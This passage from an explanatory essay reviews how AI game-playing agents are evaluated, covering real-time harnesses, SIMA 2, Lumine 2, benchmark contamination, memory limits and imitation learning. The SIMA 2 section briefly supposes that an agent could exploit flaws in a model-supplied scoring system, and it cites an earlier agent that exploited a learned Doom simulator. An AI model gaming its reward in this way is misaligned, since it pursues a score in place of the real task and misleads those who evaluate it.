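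The secret games were meant to test whether models could cope with something new, but the scores were too low to tell. Every model scored zero on the secret games, and nearly every score on the public games was zero too. If a model had completed 40% of the public games and 10% of equally hard secret ones, the difference would have suggested that it relied on prior knowledge.

### What pausing the game isolates

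All five models are now long out of date. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer one, GPT-6.1 Sol, and measured how much its performance drops when the game doesn't wait for it to decide. Its median decision took 6.1 seconds. Doom would run through about 213 frames in that time, so the model would be responding to an old frame and could act only about ten times a minute. ViZDoom likewise waits for the agent in its synchronous mode but not in its asynchronous mode.

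Zhao and colleagues used two sets of games. They collected the first, AFK-Bench, from 120 browser games. The second, *GameWorld* (2026), has 170 tasks in 34 games and normally pauses while the model decides, so that slow models are not at a disadvantage. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes with GPT-6.1 Sol under two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a game).

| Harness | AFK-Bench, paused | AFK-Bench, real time | GameWorld, paused | GameWorld, real time |
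|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 56.1 | 38.3 | 84.1 | 42.9 |
| AutoPILOT | 73.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 80.0 |

VISTA lets the model look back at earlier frames but allows at most one action per decision. With AutoPILOT, the model can also send a sequence of actions, or write a short program that reads the screen and plays by itself for up to two minutes. In one space shooter, the program found the ship and enemy bullets by colour and dodged while firing.

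VISTA did worse on AFK-Bench when the games ran in real time than when they were paused, and most of the drop came from the 40 games that punish a player who does nothing. Its success rate on those games fell from 56.7% to 16.7%. On the other two groups of 40 games, it fell by about 7 points on average. Extra reasoning raised VISTA's success rate by only 4 to 7 points.

Pausing the game keeps slow decisions from hurting the score, but the score still depends on the harness as well as the model. With the game paused, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, succeeded in 1.7% of episodes with VISTA and 26.7% with AutoPILOT. Each episode allowed 100 calls to the model, and under AutoPILOT one call could carry out an entire plan.

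Performance in browser games is a poor guide to first-person navigation, so we can't predict from these results how GPT-6.1 Sol would do in Doom II. Given these results, though, the near-zero scores from 2025 no longer reflect what current models can do in video games.

### Following instructions in many games

An agent can show skill in a game by following instructions as well as by finishing it. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that follows everyday-language instructions in a variety of 3D games, and said that high scores were not the aim. Such an agent might be asked to chop down a tree or open a map.

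Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) presents the successor as a gaming companion that uses the company's Gemini model to reason about its goals and talk with the player. The agent came much closer to human performance than its predecessor across a range of games, and it also coped with environments it had not trained in.

Tests of this kind give the agent its goal, which makes them easier to compare across games, since "chop down a tree" means roughly the same thing in any game with trees. But an agent could carry out many separate instructions and still fail to finish a game, because it would also have to decide what to do next and remember what it has already done.

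SIMA 2 can also practise in a new environment without human help. Gemini invents tasks and scores the agent's attempts, and the agent learns from those scores. This is reinforcement learning again, but nobody has to program a reward for every game. The agent could exploit flaws in the scoring, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited flaws in their learned copy of Doom. If Gemini scores a failed attempt as a success, the agent learns to repeat the failure. A fair test of such practice therefore needs a different judge from the one that supplied the rewards.

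### Lumine 2

Lumine 2 learned from more than 10,000 hours of gameplay across 134 games, an average of about 75 hours per game. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, reports that the agent builds on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. It reads the screen and chooses a keyboard or mouse action five times a second. The agent and the game run together on one consumer graphics card.

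The agent has one memory that holds the last 24 seconds of play, or about 120 images, and another that stores its reasoning from the past several minutes. The original *Lumine* (2025) kept only 20 images along with its previous reasoning steps.

Lumine 2 finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a first-person role-playing game, in 23.7 hours and the main story of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. Zou describes it as the first agent to complete the main stories of modern big-budget games. It also finished the first major storyline of Genshin Impact in 14.3 hours, starting from a new account. Faisal reports that it took a World of Warcraft character to level 31 in 21 hours.

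Lumine 2 completed the main story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was not in its training. It also made progress in games that were entirely absent from training, including Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero. According to Faisal, the evaluation covered 35 games, 14 of them unseen, and the agent made hours of progress in each.

"Hours of progress" is hard to compare across games. A player may get a new mission every ten minutes in one game and need two hours to get past the first boss in another. The results therefore don't show the generalisation gap, which is how much worse Lumine 2 plays in an unseen game than in a familiar one.

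The completion times also don't show how reliable the agent is. Faisal notes that the published material has no success rates or retry counts for individual games, so 23.7 hours could be a typical run or the best of several. That time is 13% less than the 27.3 hours an average player needs, but many players spend time exploring, so the comparison doesn't mean much.

### How unfamiliar is an unseen game?

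Phantom Liberty has its own story and places, but it keeps the controls, menus and combat of Cyberpunk 2077, so it is closer to a set of new levels than to a new game. An agent that can already drive, shoot and use the menus in Cyberpunk 2077 has much less left to learn than it would in a new game. Finishing Phantom Liberty is still harder than passing a new level in Procgen, because the agent has to follow a long story through many different missions.

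Honkai: Star Rail is a better test of transfer because it is a separate game with different combat, although miHoYo makes both it and Genshin Impact, and the two share many conventions. The original Lumine agent trained in Genshin Impact and then played Honkai: Star Rail and Wuthering Waves without further training. *Lumine* suggests that the agent had learned general skills such as moving through 3D spaces and operating 2D menus. That is plausible, and those skills are useful in many games, partly because commercial games are similar. Most use the same keys for walking and the mouse for looking around.

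Researchers could check how much the agent relies on these conventions by swapping the keys in a familiar game and telling the agent about the change. A person would be clumsy for a few minutes and then adapt. If the agent kept pressing the old keys, its success in unseen games would probably depend a lot on those games having standard controls.

Another problem is that the base model's pretraining data may include guides to the test games, which is known as contamination. Phantom Liberty came out in 2023, so guides to its missions had been online for years before Lumine 2 appeared. Zou can check which games are in the gameplay recordings, but a different company pretrained the base model on text and images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in VideoGameBench, since guides and video walkthroughs exist for virtually every game.

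An agent can learn from a guide where to go and what to do there, but not how to control the mouse. The models in VideoGameBench had probably seen descriptions of the Zelda game in pretraining, but they still couldn't get out of the first room. Contamination matters more for an agent like Lumine 2, which has good enough control to act on what it knows.

Faldor and colleagues gave the Gemini agents that beat Minecraft no plan, but the agents had iron tools 14 minutes after their first program. They almost certainly knew the recipes from pretraining, whereas DreamerV3 had to discover by trial and error how to make such tools. That prior knowledge is fine if the aim is to win, but it makes the run poor evidence about how the agents would handle a game with unknown recipes.

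There are a few ways to reduce contamination, and none is perfect:

- Secret games work only while they stay secret. Testing a commercial model over the internet sends images of the game to the company that runs the model.
- A game released after pretraining ended can't have left walkthroughs in the data, though its trailers and earlier games in the series might have. It also stops being new once the next model comes out.
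- Researchers can change a familiar game, for example by moving a key to another room. A guide then leads the agent to the wrong place. But the change may also make the game easier or harder, as the lava floor did in LevDoom.

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo et al., 2026) is a benchmark of six popular games that includes measures against contamination. It also lets researchers switch the harness's perception, memory and reasoning modules on and off, which helps with the related problem that a model may recognise a game but still fail to read the screen.

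### Memory and learning during play

Zou concludes that low-level control is no longer the main obstacle for Lumine 2. Its recurring failures instead suggest problems with memory for images and text, and with in-context learning, which means improving from recent experience without changing the network's weights.

The agent's memory for images covers less than 0.03% of the Cyberpunk 2077 run, and even ten minutes of stored reasoning would cover only 0.7%. The agent could still finish the story, probably because modern games display much of what the player would otherwise have to remember. A mission log lists the next objective, and a marker on the screen shows the way. An old Doom level has neither, so after picking up a key, the player has to remember where the locked door was. A few minutes in such a level may therefore test memory more than a day of Cyberpunk 2077.

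A longer memory gives the model more to process at each step, which makes it harder to act in time. *ZETA* (2026) introduces another agent for big-budget games, and the agent deals with this by splitting the work between two systems. One reacts quickly to the screen, while the slower one reasons about the task and manages the memory.

Models seem to be weak at in-context learning even when speed and control don't matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times in a row. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They could take notes, and they knew that only the final fifth of their playthroughs counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21.

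People can need dozens of playthroughs to master this game, so 30 attempts is not many, but a person would normally improve at least a little over that number. The three models are also no longer the newest. In Zhao and colleagues' space shooter, GPT-6.1 Sol lost three times, then wrote a program that won within the first 90 seconds of play. It may have learned from its losses, or it may just have needed a faster way to act.

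Completion times can't show whether Lumine 2 learns as it plays, because the missions change and usually get harder. A better test would repeat the same kind of challenge several times in an unseen game and compare the first attempt with the last, as Dhiman and colleagues did when they sent their agent back to a goal it had already found.

### Imitation and reward

Much of this evidence is not about reinforcement learning. The original Lumine kept the standard training objective of a language model, so it learned to predict a player's next action much as such a model predicts the next word. This is imitation learning. The agent adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as likely as possible:

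$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid o_{t-k}, \ldots, o_t\right)$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded action, and $k$ is the number of earlier observations the agent keeps in memory. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the formula has no reward term.

An agent that learns by imitation doesn't have to find rewards on its own. A recording of someone solving Mountain Car includes the climb up the left slope, which random pushes almost never produce. This saves a lot of exploration in big-budget games, where a mission can take an hour. Each of Petrenko and colleagues' Doom duelling agents needed about 20,000 hours of game time to learn by reward. Lumine 2 used about half as many hours for 134 games, not counting what its base model had already learned.

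Recordings are also easy to find in large numbers. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games, after automatically extracting the players' actions. The project page reports up to 52% higher success rates on unseen games than models trained from scratch. This is a relative, best-case figure, so it could mean a rise from 10% to about 15%, or from 50% to 76%. The comparison also suggests that both models had some training on the new game, so it measures how much earlier training helps an agent learn a new game more than how well the agent plays without practice.

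Game companies are working on such models too. TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026) describes a family of open models by miHoYo researchers and their university partners.

An agent trained by imitation does poorly when the player's choices depend on something the player remembers and the agent doesn't. At the junction in the Doom maze, a player who has already searched the left corridor turns right. For an agent with no memory of the search, every recording shows the same wall, followed by a left turn in half of them and a right turn in the rest, so it learns to choose at random. More recordings would make its estimate of the 50% split more certain, but wouldn't help it find the medikit.

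Small mistakes can also take the agent into situations that good players rarely get into, where it has little to imitate. At five actions a second, 23.7 hours amount to about 427,000 decisions. If one decision in 100,000 ruined the run for good, the chance of reaching the end would be

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{427{,}000} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4%. Lumine 2 must therefore either recover from most of its mistakes or play games that forgive them. Both are probably true, since a player who dies in Cyberpunk 2077 reloads a recent save.

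Practising for reward gives an agent experience of its own mistakes and can help it outperform the players it copied. But comparing Lumine 2 with the old Doom agents can't show whether imitation or practice for reward transfers better to unseen games, because their networks, pretraining and data all differ. A fair comparison would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same games, one by imitation and the other by reward, and test both on the same unseen games. Hafner and colleagues came close with Dreamer 4, which first imitated players and then improved by practising for reward, but they tested it only in Minecraft, the game it had learned from.
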